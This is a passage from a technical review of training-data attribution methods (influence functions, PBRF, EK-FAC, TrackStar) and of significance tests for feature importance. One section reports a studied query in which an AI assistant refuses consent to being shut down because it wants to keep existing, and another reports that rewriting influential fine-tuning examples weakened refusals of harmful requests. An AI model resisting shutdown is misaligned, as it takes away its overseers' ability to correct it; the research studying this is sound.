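In further experiments on a digit network, weight decay reduced all five components, which agrees with the Iris result of Basu and colleagues. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap, so a more accurate calculation can be further from the effect of ordinary retraining. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth, and wider networks had smaller linearisation errors.

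The two groups also disagree about the warm-start gap. Basu and colleagues retrained from the trained weights, so this gap cannot explain the failures they found. When they retrained from scratch for comparison, they got similar parameters and correlations, whereas Bae and colleagues found large differences between the two. Differences in architecture, weight decay and length of training may explain the disagreement.

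### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then define the kind of retraining that the damped formula does approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To find the effect of removing example $z$, it solves

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\bigl(f(\theta,x_i),f(\hat\theta,x_i)\bigr)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

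Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not it had converged, and $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's output for training input $x_i$.

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were. It uses the Bregman divergence

$$D_i(y,\hat y)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(\hat y)-\nabla\ell_i(\hat y)^\top(y-\hat y)$$

where $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the output is $y$. The divergence is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the old output $\hat y$. For the usual losses it is never negative, and it is zero if the output stays the same. If the loss is half the squared error, the divergence is half the squared change in the output. For squared error and for the usual classification loss, this term amounts to training the model on its own predictions instead of the real labels. Without the second term, $\hat\theta$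 would already be the best solution, so there is no unfinished training to complete.

The second term subtracts the loss on $z$, which cancels that example's contribution to training and pushes the model to do worse on it. The third term penalises changes in the parameters, and the damping constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why the first term matters. Suppose training stopped early, at an estimate of 0.76. Retraining without the 10 until convergence gives 2, so removing the largest number appears to raise the estimate by 1.24. The influence function predicts a fall of 2.31. The PBRF without damping gives a fall of 3.08, because it ignores the unfinished training. The difference between these two falls is linearisation error, which is large here because the 10 is a quarter of the data.

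Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of retraining on MNIST. The table shows the rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
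| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates match the PBRF (Pearson correlations of 0.81 to 0.99) far better than they match either form of ordinary retraining. The correlations with ordinary retraining are much lower than the 0.86 that Koh and Liang reported, perhaps partly because the two studies removed different kinds of training examples. Koh and Liang removed the most influential ones, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones, most of which probably have little effect on a given test image.

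### What the PBRF means for someone removing data

The PBRF gives influence estimates a clear meaning for networks that violate the original assumptions. Researchers can also use it to check whether a new solver or Hessian approximation is an improvement, which is hard when retraining results differ from the estimates for unrelated reasons.

Bae and colleagues also show that some of the mismatch comes from using the wrong comparison. They continued training once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the two runs as the effect of removal. For the four numbers, this gives 2 − 4 = −2, a fall, as expected. On four datasets, influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.05 to 0.44 with ordinary retraining from the trained weights, and 0.52 to 0.92 with the difference between the two continued runs. Because these runs actually remove the example,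 they are better evidence for influence functions than agreement with the PBRF is.

However, the damped influence estimate agrees with the PBRF partly by construction, because it is a linear approximation to the PBRF and uses the same value of $\lambda$. A high correlation shows that the approximation and the solver are accurate, but not that the PBRF measures what a user cares about. Raising $\lambda$ can improve the agreement while moving both quantities further from the effect of ordinary retraining.

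For neural networks, influence estimates had correlations close to zero with the results of retraining from scratch, so they give a hospital little help in predicting how a new model would behave without one patient's record. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is more useful for finding which records the existing model depends on, because it stays close to that model. But a high score does not show that a model trained without the record would have made a different prediction.

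Bae and colleagues argue that many uses do not require an accurate estimate of what retraining would do. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images in a digit dataset, then ranked all the images by how much they estimated that removing each one would change its own loss. Checking the top 20% found more than 80% of the wrong labels, whether the ranking used influence functions or the PBRF. Checking 20% of the images at random would find about 20% of the wrong labels, but sorting the images by their loss might also work well. Koh and Liang had compared influence functions with sorting by loss on emails with 10% of the spam labels flipped, and influence functions did better.

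### Removing groups of examples

The effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital, is easier to measure than the effect of a single record but harder to estimate with the formula. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Koh, Ang and colleagues, which found that sums of individual influences can rank groups well but give very inaccurate estimates of the size of their effects. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rises sharply as more data is removed, and that the warm-start gap also grows.

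One reason is that removing a group also removes its share of the curvature. Choi and colleagues describe several corrections for this, including a second-order method by Basu, You and Feizi (2020) and a method by Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) that adds up a separate Newton step for each example. The differences are easy to see when the 3 and the 10 are removed from the four numbers, which lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5:

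| Method | Predicted change in mean |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of individual influences | −1.25 |
| Second-order expansion | −1.88 |
| Sum of separate Newton steps | −1.67 |
| One Newton step for the whole group | −2.50 |
| True change | −2.50 |

A second-order expansion adds the next term of the series in the examples' weights, which recovers part of the missing curvature. A Newton step gives the exact effect of removing either number alone, but the sum of the two steps does not give the exact effect of removing both. A single Newton step for the group does, because it uses the curvature of the remaining data and the loss here is quadratic, which is not true of most models.

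Choi and colleagues point out that a sum also hides how much the examples in a group differ in their effects. If 50 examples each raise the test loss by 0.01 and 50 each lower it by 0.01, their total is zero, the same as for 100 examples with no effect. The researchers measure these differences by the variance of the individual influence scores. In all three models they tested, random groups with more varied scores tended to have larger errors in their estimated effects.

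To reduce these errors, Choi and colleagues split each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients. They calculate the parameter change due to each cluster, then rescale the two changes separately to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. With one cluster, the method can only rescale the group's total effect. That would be enough for the four numbers, where the predicted change of −1.25 only needs to be doubled.

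They tested the method on 100 random groups and 100 test examples per model, using $R^2$, which penalises errors in size as well as in order. Rescaling the group's total already gave a higher $R^2$ than the plain sum for all three models. Using two clusters instead of one raised the median $R^2$ further:

- For a logistic regression that separates dogs from fish, with 30% of the data removed, it rose from 0.891 to 0.945.
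- For a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, with 1% removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975.
- For a fully connected network on MNIST, with 10% removed, it rose from 0.993 to 0.995.

These scores measure agreement with the PBRF, not with real retraining. For a logistic regression trained to its minimum, the PBRF and retraining differ only by the damping penalty, so the first result may well carry over to real removal. The neural network results may not, because all three gaps between the PBRF and retraining remain. Random groups also tend to resemble the whole dataset, while patients from one hospital may all differ from the rest in the same way.

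### Random variation between training runs

Because training is random, comparing one run that includes a training record with one that omits it measures random variation between runs as well as the effect of removing the record. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. Suppose that the loss on one patient varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that removing a record changes the average loss by 0.001 (these figures are invented). For this change to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need 80,000 runs with the record and 80,000 without. If removing a group of records changed the average loss by 0.1, eight runs of each kind would be enough.

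Researchers can also try to remove the noise by repeating the same random choices. Bae and colleagues retrained from scratch with the original starting weights and, for as long as the original training had lasted, the same order of batches. The correlations with influence estimates were still close to zero. Even with the same random choices, removing an example can still produce a large response, because it can change an early training step and lead the network to a different minimum.

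An average can also miss part of the effect. Suppose half of the training runs give a patient a 20% risk and half give 60%, but every run gives 40% if one record is removed. The record doesn't change the average prediction, but it changes the prediction from any one model by 20 percentage points. Detecting this requires comparing the full distribution of predictions with and without the record, which again takes many training runs.

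## Filtering and retraining experiments on language models

Retraining a large language model thousands of times to average out random variation between runs is too expensive. Computing a gradient once for every passage in the training text costs about as much as training the model, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. Researchers therefore check attribution on language models in cheaper ways. Some remove thousands of sentences at once from a small model's training text and retrain it. Others use a larger model without retraining it and check whether the most influential passages contain the fact that the model stated.

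### Approximating the Hessian with K-FAC and EK-FAC

A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces this part with two matrices of a million entries each.

Let $a$ be the layer's inputs and $s$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i s_j$. The Gauss–Newton Hessian consists of averages of products of such gradients, with the "correct" next words drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC assumes that weights in different layers do not interact, and that $a$ and $s$ are independent of each other. The matrix for the layer then splits into two factors:

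$$G\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. If $V$ is a gradient arranged as a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$, which requires inverting only two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices.

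The independence assumption can be badly wrong. In a layer with a single weight, where half of the time $a=1$ and $s=2$ and otherwise both are zero, the average of $a^2s^2$ is 2. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ (0.5) by the average of $s^2$ (2) and gets 1, half the true curvature. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from real gradients, so it gets 2 in this example. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

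They compared EK-FAC with the iterative solver LiSSA by how closely each matched the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the results of ordinary retraining. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, and it was much faster for explaining several predictions. Both did better than gradient similarity, which multiplies the two gradients without correcting for curvature.

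Computing gradients for the training text is the other step that takes a lot of computation. Grosse and colleagues first tried using shared words to narrow the search to 10,000 passages per query, but that could exclude related passages written in different words. Their main method compresses the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then computes each training gradient once and compares it with every query gradient. They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, only a fraction of the training text.

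### TrackStar and normalised scores

TrackStar compresses the training gradients instead, so that a user can store them once and search them for any later query. It comes from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. For each passage or query $z$, TrackStar computes

$$u(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\sqrt V}$$

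Here $V$ is the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, which the optimiser estimated during training. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. The random matrix $P$ shortens the result to 65,536 numbers. $R$ contains the average products of these shortened gradients and replaces the Hessian. The method applies $R^{-1/2}$ to the shortened gradients of both the passage and the query, so their product contains the full inverse $R^{-1}$.

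Chang and colleagues calculate $R$ partly from the queries because questions about facts often share a template, such as "is located in the following country". Without this step, many of the top passages merely resembled the template. The final score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

Dividing by gradient length matters because long or unusual passages tend to have large gradients and can appear in the results for every query. Suppose a long web page has a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query, while a relevant sentence has a gradient of length 4 and a cosine of 0.9. If the query vector has length 1, the dot products are 5 and 3.6, so the page ranks first, but ranking by cosine puts the sentence first. When Chang and colleagues searched 365 million web passages for supporting facts, gradient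 similarity without normalisation almost never ranked one near the top, but normalisation made it useful.

A normalised score favours passages that affect the query a lot relative to their effect on the model as a whole. This helps to find relevant text, but the score no longer estimates how much the prediction would change if the passage were removed, so it is unsuitable for calculating how much each passage contributed.

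### What Grosse and colleagues found in large models

Grosse and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, applied influence functions to four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They were the first to use the method on language models this large, and they described how the most influential passages changed with model size.

In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that it will be shut down and asks for its consent, and the assistant refuses because it would like to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short phrases such as "continue existing" with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second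 described a man close to death in the desert. These passages shared few words with the query but had a related theme.

No single passage had much influence on a response. An influence of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole response by about 2.7, but values above 0.1 were rare. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. So even a correct list of ten passages would explain only a small part of why a large model gave a particular answer.

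Word order also affected influence. A passage had a strong influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. Reversing the order reduced its influence to nearly zero.

These examples are suggestive, but they were selected. Some of the highest-scoring passages looked irrelevant and scored highly because of a few tokens. Grosse and colleagues usually skipped these and showed the next passage, but acknowledged not knowing whether they were errors or real influences. The responses came from an assistant with further training, but the scores are for smaller models without that training. Nobody retrained these models without the science-fiction scene, so the evidence connecting it to the refusal is the formula and a reader's sense that the two are alike.

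### Removing a grammar pattern or a fact

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a three-step test in which the relevant training text is known in advance.

1. Choose a property, such as a grammar pattern, and separate every training sentence that has it from the rest.
2. Train one model on all the text and another without those sentences. Keep only the test queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
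3. Rank the training sentences by influence on each of these queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

For grammar, each query is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, and a model gets it right by giving the correct sentence the higher probability. Training sentences are ranked by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The four patterns were:

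- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- **Questions with "which":** "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
- **Words that need a negative:** "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".

The models were GPT-2 small or medium architectures trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Filtering had a clear effect on most of the grammar patterns. For words that need a negative, accuracy in the largest experiment fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

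Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity with BM25, a standard search method that does not use the model. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table gives the highest share of top-ten sentences with the target property for the models trained on the most text.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
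| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifiers after "there" | up to 86% | worse |
| Questions with "which" | at most 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | at most 51% | worse |
| Reflexives | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | at most 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | at most 26% | worse |

BM25's perfect score on reflexives probably comes from the way the test ranks sentences. The two sentences in a pair differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one BM25 score from the other ranks sentences containing the right word highest. Nearly all of those sentences have the property being tested. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the same subtraction ranks sentences containing "France" highest, and many of them don't mention Paris.

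K-FAC was the best influence method on all four grammar patterns, and TrackStar was the best on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC because the correction in EK-FAC did not clearly improve their results.

Someone who wants to explain a real prediction often has no matching wrong answer to subtract. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there", "which" and facts, but was not enough to find the relevant sentences for reflexives and words that need a negative.

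The facts were also a less reliable test than the grammar patterns. Each fact was a relation between two names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Filtering removed every sentence that mentioned both names and, for rarer names, sentences that mentioned only one. Yet among the 601 facts that the openly licensed text covered well enough, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%, a net loss of about 22 facts. The full model got 52 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, so the filtered model must have gotten about 30 right that the full model got wrong.

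Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can help a model answer correctly by removing competing answers. For example, a model that has never seen "Warsaw" is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Random variation between training runs could also produce changes in both directions. Some of the 52 facts may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to the removed sentences that mention them. If so, even a perfect attribution method would get a low score.

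The experiment has other limits. Each model was trained with a single random seed, and all are small by current standards. The filters missed some relevant sentences, and the influence methods searched a sample of 5 million sentences rather than the full training text.

### Sentences that help without having the property

A sentence can influence a prediction without having the property that Sindlinger and colleagues counted. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Most of the top-ten sentences without the property had a partial connection like this. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without those sentences, so they could not tell whether the models had learned from them.

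Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran that experiment for 15 grammar patterns. They trained five models, each with about 67 million parameters, on roughly 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences by normalised EK-FAC scores, set aside every sentence that contained the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text. They then retrained each model without those 60,000 sentences, from the same random weights and with the same data order.

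A comparison experiment removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing the random ones did, for every pattern and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences did.

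The effect was also fairly specific to each pattern. Removing the influential sentences for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, and on the other patterns by 0.3. So the method did not simply find sentences that are useful for learning English in general. The influential sentences shared some of the pattern's grammatical structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, but had only slightly more words in common with the test pairs than random sentences did.

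This is some of the best evidence that influence functions find training text that matters to a language model, because Dai and colleagues removed the text and measured the result. It also means the low scores for some properties in Sindlinger and colleagues' test may understate how well influence functions work.

However, the evidence is about large groups of sentences and a model's general behaviour, and does little to show whether the top ten sentences explain one prediction. The largest drops were on patterns that the full models had not learned well. On one of them, accuracy was only 31% before any removal, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself, but Dai and colleagues chose those 60,000 at random, so the comparison favours influence.

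### Finding the source of a fact

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter model and its complete training text of 160 billion tokens. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and asked two questions about the ten passages each method ranked highest.

The first question was whether a passage states the fact. The researchers measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact. It is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The second question was whether the passage affects the model. To measure this, they trained the finished model for one more step on the passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

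They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and, separately, the 365 million web passages the model had been trained on. Gecko, a text-embedding model, compares passages by meaning.

| Method | Reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | Reciprocal rank, web | Change in probability, web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
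| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. Even training on Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%. Ordinary search is therefore better for verifying an answer, while influence methods are meant for tracing where the answer came from.

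However, the second measure favours gradient methods, because a small training step changes the answer's probability roughly in proportion to the product of the two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. It also measures the effect of adding a passage to a finished model, not of removing it from the training data. If a model learned a fact early from thousands of sentences, one more such sentence may have almost no effect, even though those sentences were the source.

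Many influential passages did not state the fact but could have supported a guess. For the question of where the Ethiopian runner Alemayehu Shumye had died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Other passages had no apparent connection to the question. For example, the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded advertised a podcast about comics.

The results also depended heavily on the number of candidate sentences. TRAK, which uses compressed gradients from a linear version of the network, had a reciprocal rank of 0.401 when picking the right sentences out from 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when all 19.6 million sentences were candidates. A good result on a small set of candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a full training set.

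In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a document that supported the relevant fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. These figures are rough because Ruis and colleagues searched a sample of the training text and studied fewer than 100 predictions. Influence functions did not necessarily fail in the other cases, because the model may have relied more on other text.

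BM25 doesn't always beat gradient methods at finding passages that state a fact. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports a test on a model with 1 billion parameters, using 66 false statements (one might place a landmark in the wrong country, for example) and 5,473 candidate passages. BM25 ranked 35% of the passages stating the queried fact in its top 50, compared with 49% for gradient similarity and 50% for a related method that uses gradients from a small set of added parameters. The test had far fewer candidates than the searches by Chang and colleagues, which may help the gradient methods.

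### Removing or rewriting fine-tuning examples

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it by training it further on example instructions and responses. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the tasks they tried, even though the causes of a model's behaviour should be easier to find in the smaller fine-tuning dataset.

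"Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?" attributes the poor performance of influence functions to three problems. The approximation to the inverse Hessian is inaccurate at this scale, and fine-tuning may stop before the model reaches a minimum. More fundamentally, a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. Better approximations could help with the first problem but not the third.

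Results from Kachler and colleagues partly fit this account. They describe a test in which each method searched for 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. DataInf, which estimates the inverse Hessian, did worse than BM25. Gradient similarity, which leaves the Hessian out, did much better than both. So using a poor estimate of the Hessian may work less well than omitting it, but gradients can still help find a particular type of example.

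Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether influential examples can be used to change a model's behaviour. They examined abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four openly available models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention and selected the top and bottom 2.5%.

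If the influence estimates were accurate, deleting the most helpful examples should make the model abstain less often, and doubling their weight should make it abstain more often. Deleting the most harmful examples or doubling their weight should have the opposite effects. But the effects were small and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

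Luo and colleagues then kept the instructions in the same examples but replaced the responses. The models abstained more often when the new responses were abstentions and less often when they were answers. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples. They were strongest for the types of unanswerable question used to calculate the influence scores.

Influence functions were therefore useful for finding where to intervene, even though they did not predict the effect of the change they are supposed to describe. But this does not show that the selected examples caused the original behaviour. Many were questions with no good answer, which made them well suited to teaching a model when to abstain. Rewriting them also added new information to the data, so it did not test whether the old information mattered, as deletion does.

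A second experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model tested how it refuses harmful requests, and the results were more mixed. On one benchmark, rewriting the most helpful examples to discourage refusal lowered the safety score from 0.841 to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.334 and 0.346. Rewriting the examples to encourage refusal improved most safety scores, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

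Deletion had a clear effect in the grammar experiments, where Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of the data. One likely reason is that their models started from random weights and had no other source of grammar. The models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned from a huge body of text, so deleting some of the fine-tuning examples may have left most of the models' tendency to abstain intact.

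### How far attribution methods agree

Two methods that measure influence on the same prediction should rank the training examples similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and ranked 1,000 training documents for each combination.

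Methods from different families usually produced very different rankings, and this hardly depended on the model. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was close to zero. Word matching was often driven by repeated phrases in the prompts, while gradient and embedding methods were more likely to group examples that called for a similar kind of response. A user who replaces an influence calculation with a text search to save computation is therefore likely to get a different explanation.

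The results for gradient similarity and the full influence function, which differ only in the inverse Hessian, were more surprising. Their rank correlation was also negligible on average, but when Schoenegger and Roth picked two documents at random, the scores from one method usually predicted which document the other would rank higher. Across the study, such predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only for methods in the same family. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual examples without agreeing on the full ranking.

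A simpler explanation may be that Schoenegger and Roth fit a separate prediction rule for each test input, and that rule can learn to reverse the order of pairs. Without this reversal, the two measures cannot differ much for a single test input, because a ranking is made up of pairwise comparisons. If two methods order 75% of pairs the same way, Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) is 0.5. If they order 75% of pairs in opposite ways, the correlation is −0.5, but the rule would still get an accuracy of 75% by reversing the order.

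An average correlation near zero could therefore mean that the two methods agree on some test inputs and give nearly opposite rankings on others. Such disagreement would be serious for someone trying to explain a single prediction, because the training examples that one method lists as most helpful could be the ones the other lists as most harmful.

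## How the significance tests perform on simulated data and on real models

The guarantees for significance tests assume conditions that real inputs rarely meet, such as independence between the tests. Simulations can show whether a test still keeps its false discovery rate (FDR) near the target when these conditions fail, because their designers know which features are important. Nobody knows this for a real model, so results on real models are weaker evidence that a test controls the FDR.

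### Simulations with a known answer

In the simulations by Burns and colleagues, each feature has a 30% chance of being drawn from an "interesting" distribution centred on 4 rather than from the background distribution. In one set of inputs, the features are independent and the background is centred on 0. In the other, each feature's background is centred on a weighted sum of the features before it, so the features are correlated. The tests draw substitute values from the true background distribution, which a user with real data could only approximate.

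They used these inputs to test explanations of two models:

- **A neural network with 25 inputs**, trained until it could predict the sum of their absolute values almost perfectly. A feature is important if its value came from the interesting distribution.
- **A discontinuous model with 100 inputs in 50 pairs.** A pair adds a fixed amount to the output if both of its values are at least 3 in size, and otherwise adds nothing. A feature is important if its value came from the interesting distribution and its partner's value is at least 3 in size.

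The table shows results for two tests at a target FDR of 0.2. The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) redraws each feature many times, and the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) redraws it once. Both are the one-sided versions, which look for features that raise the output.

| Features | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
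| Independent | Discontinuous | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |
| Correlated | Discontinuous | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |

The IRT's FDR of 0.139 is almost exactly what theory predicts. For independent tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule holds the FDR to the target times the share of unimportant features, which here is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The OSFT exceeded the target once, with an FDR of 0.212, but that was in the setting that comes closest to meeting the conditions of its proof, so the small excess may well be chance. None of the two-sided versions exceeded the target.

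Power varied much more than the FDR. In the discontinuous model, about 16% of the interesting values fall below 3. These values can be important by the definition above, but their pair adds nothing to the output, so replacing them cannot lower the output. With independent features, the maximum power is therefore about 84%, which the OSFT reached.

The IRT found less than half of that, probably because it used only 100 redraws, which made 1/101 its smallest possible p-value. With 100 features and a 20% target, at least five features must reach that p-value before the Benjamini–Hochberg rule reports any. An average input had only six or seven features that the test could detect, so on many inputs fewer than five must have reached it.

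With correlated features, both tests found almost no significant features in the discontinuous model, probably because the background is no longer centred on 0. Substituted values can then also pass the threshold of 3, so replacing an important feature often leaves the output unchanged, while unimportant features raise or lower it by chance. The FDR was low, but the tests found too few features for this to show that they work well.

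### The comparison with LIME, SHAP and L2X

To compare the tests with LIME and SHAP, Burns and colleagues selected features in descending order of their LIME or SHAP score. At each step, they measured the false discovery rate (FDR) and power using the features known to be important. For each FDR limit, they then recorded the highest power each method reached within that limit. A user could not do this on a real model, so the comparison overstates the power of LIME and SHAP.

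They treated L2X similarly. L2X trains a second network to choose the features that carry the most information about the output. For the neural network, they also included three gradient-based methods.

Over ten runs of 100 inputs each, the IRT and OSFT had higher power than the other methods at the FDR levels of interest, except on the neural network with independent features. There, they performed about as well as the best of the other methods. That network adds up absolute values, so any method that ranks features by size should do well on it.

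However, the comparison also favours the significance tests because it uses their definition of importance. A value of 2.5 adds the same amount to the neural network's sum whichever distribution it came from, but it counts as important only if it came from the interesting one. SHAP divides a prediction among the features and isn't designed to make that distinction. The results show that the tests identify importance well under this definition, and better than LIME and SHAP scores do.

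### Patches of an image

Burns and colleagues then applied the OSFT to Inception v3, an image classifier, using 50 photographs from ImageNet. They drew boxes by hand around objects, parts of objects and pieces of background. A generative model filled each box with plausible background, and the test measured how far the score for the predicted class fell. At a 20% target, the test selected 72 of the 222 boxes, or 32%.

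Drawing boxes by hand would take too long in a large audit, so an object detector also proposed boxes, and random ones were added where there was room. The test selected 50 of these 169 patches, or 30%.

The selected patches often contained the object named in the label. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier may rely on the background, in which case a correct explanation would look wrong. Burns and colleagues warn against judging explanations by eye, after finding an image in which the OSFT and LIME selected different animals. The percentages do not measure accuracy either. If the FDR guarantee held, about 14 or fewer of the 72 hand-drawn patches would be false findings on average, but there is no way to tell which ones.

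Repeating the test under slightly different conditions at least shows how stable it is. Burns and colleagues moved each automatically chosen box by one pixel in each of the four diagonal directions and ran the test again each time. They compared every pair of the five resulting lists of selected boxes by dividing the number of boxes on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.749. Two lists of 50 boxes with that score would share about 43, so a shift too small to notice would change roughly one selected box in seven.

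Many of the odd selections came from unrealistic substitutes. In a photograph of an airship, the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.970. Replacing the patch containing the airship lowered this to 0.052, and the test rightly selected that patch. It also selected an ordinary patch of sky, because the generative model had filled it badly, which lowered the probability to 0.811.

A user can catch this kind of mistake by looking at the filled-in image, which Burns and colleagues consider an advantage of their approach. But the sky patch is not a false finding by the test's definition, because the output did fall when the substitute replaced it. Controlling the FDR therefore does not protect against bad substitutes. Burns and colleagues suggest using another model to filter out unrealistic substitutes, but they did not test this.

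### Words in film reviews

The text experiment used a version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.1% accuracy. The two-sided OSFT selected about 4% of the 95,518 words and word pieces, or roughly four per review. Many were words that a person would also pick, such as "terrible", "pleased" and "wonderful", but others are harder to judge. In a positive review that the model had classified as negative, the test selected "disappointed" and "destroyed", but also "You" and "though". The last two could be false findings or reflect a quirk of the model, or the substitutes could have changed the meaning of the sentence.

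Checking substitutes by hand is a safeguard that works for a few photographs, but it is also impractical for 95,518 substitutes. Testing words one at a time misses combinations, so Burns and colleagues propose testing whole phrases as single features.

### Features across a whole dataset

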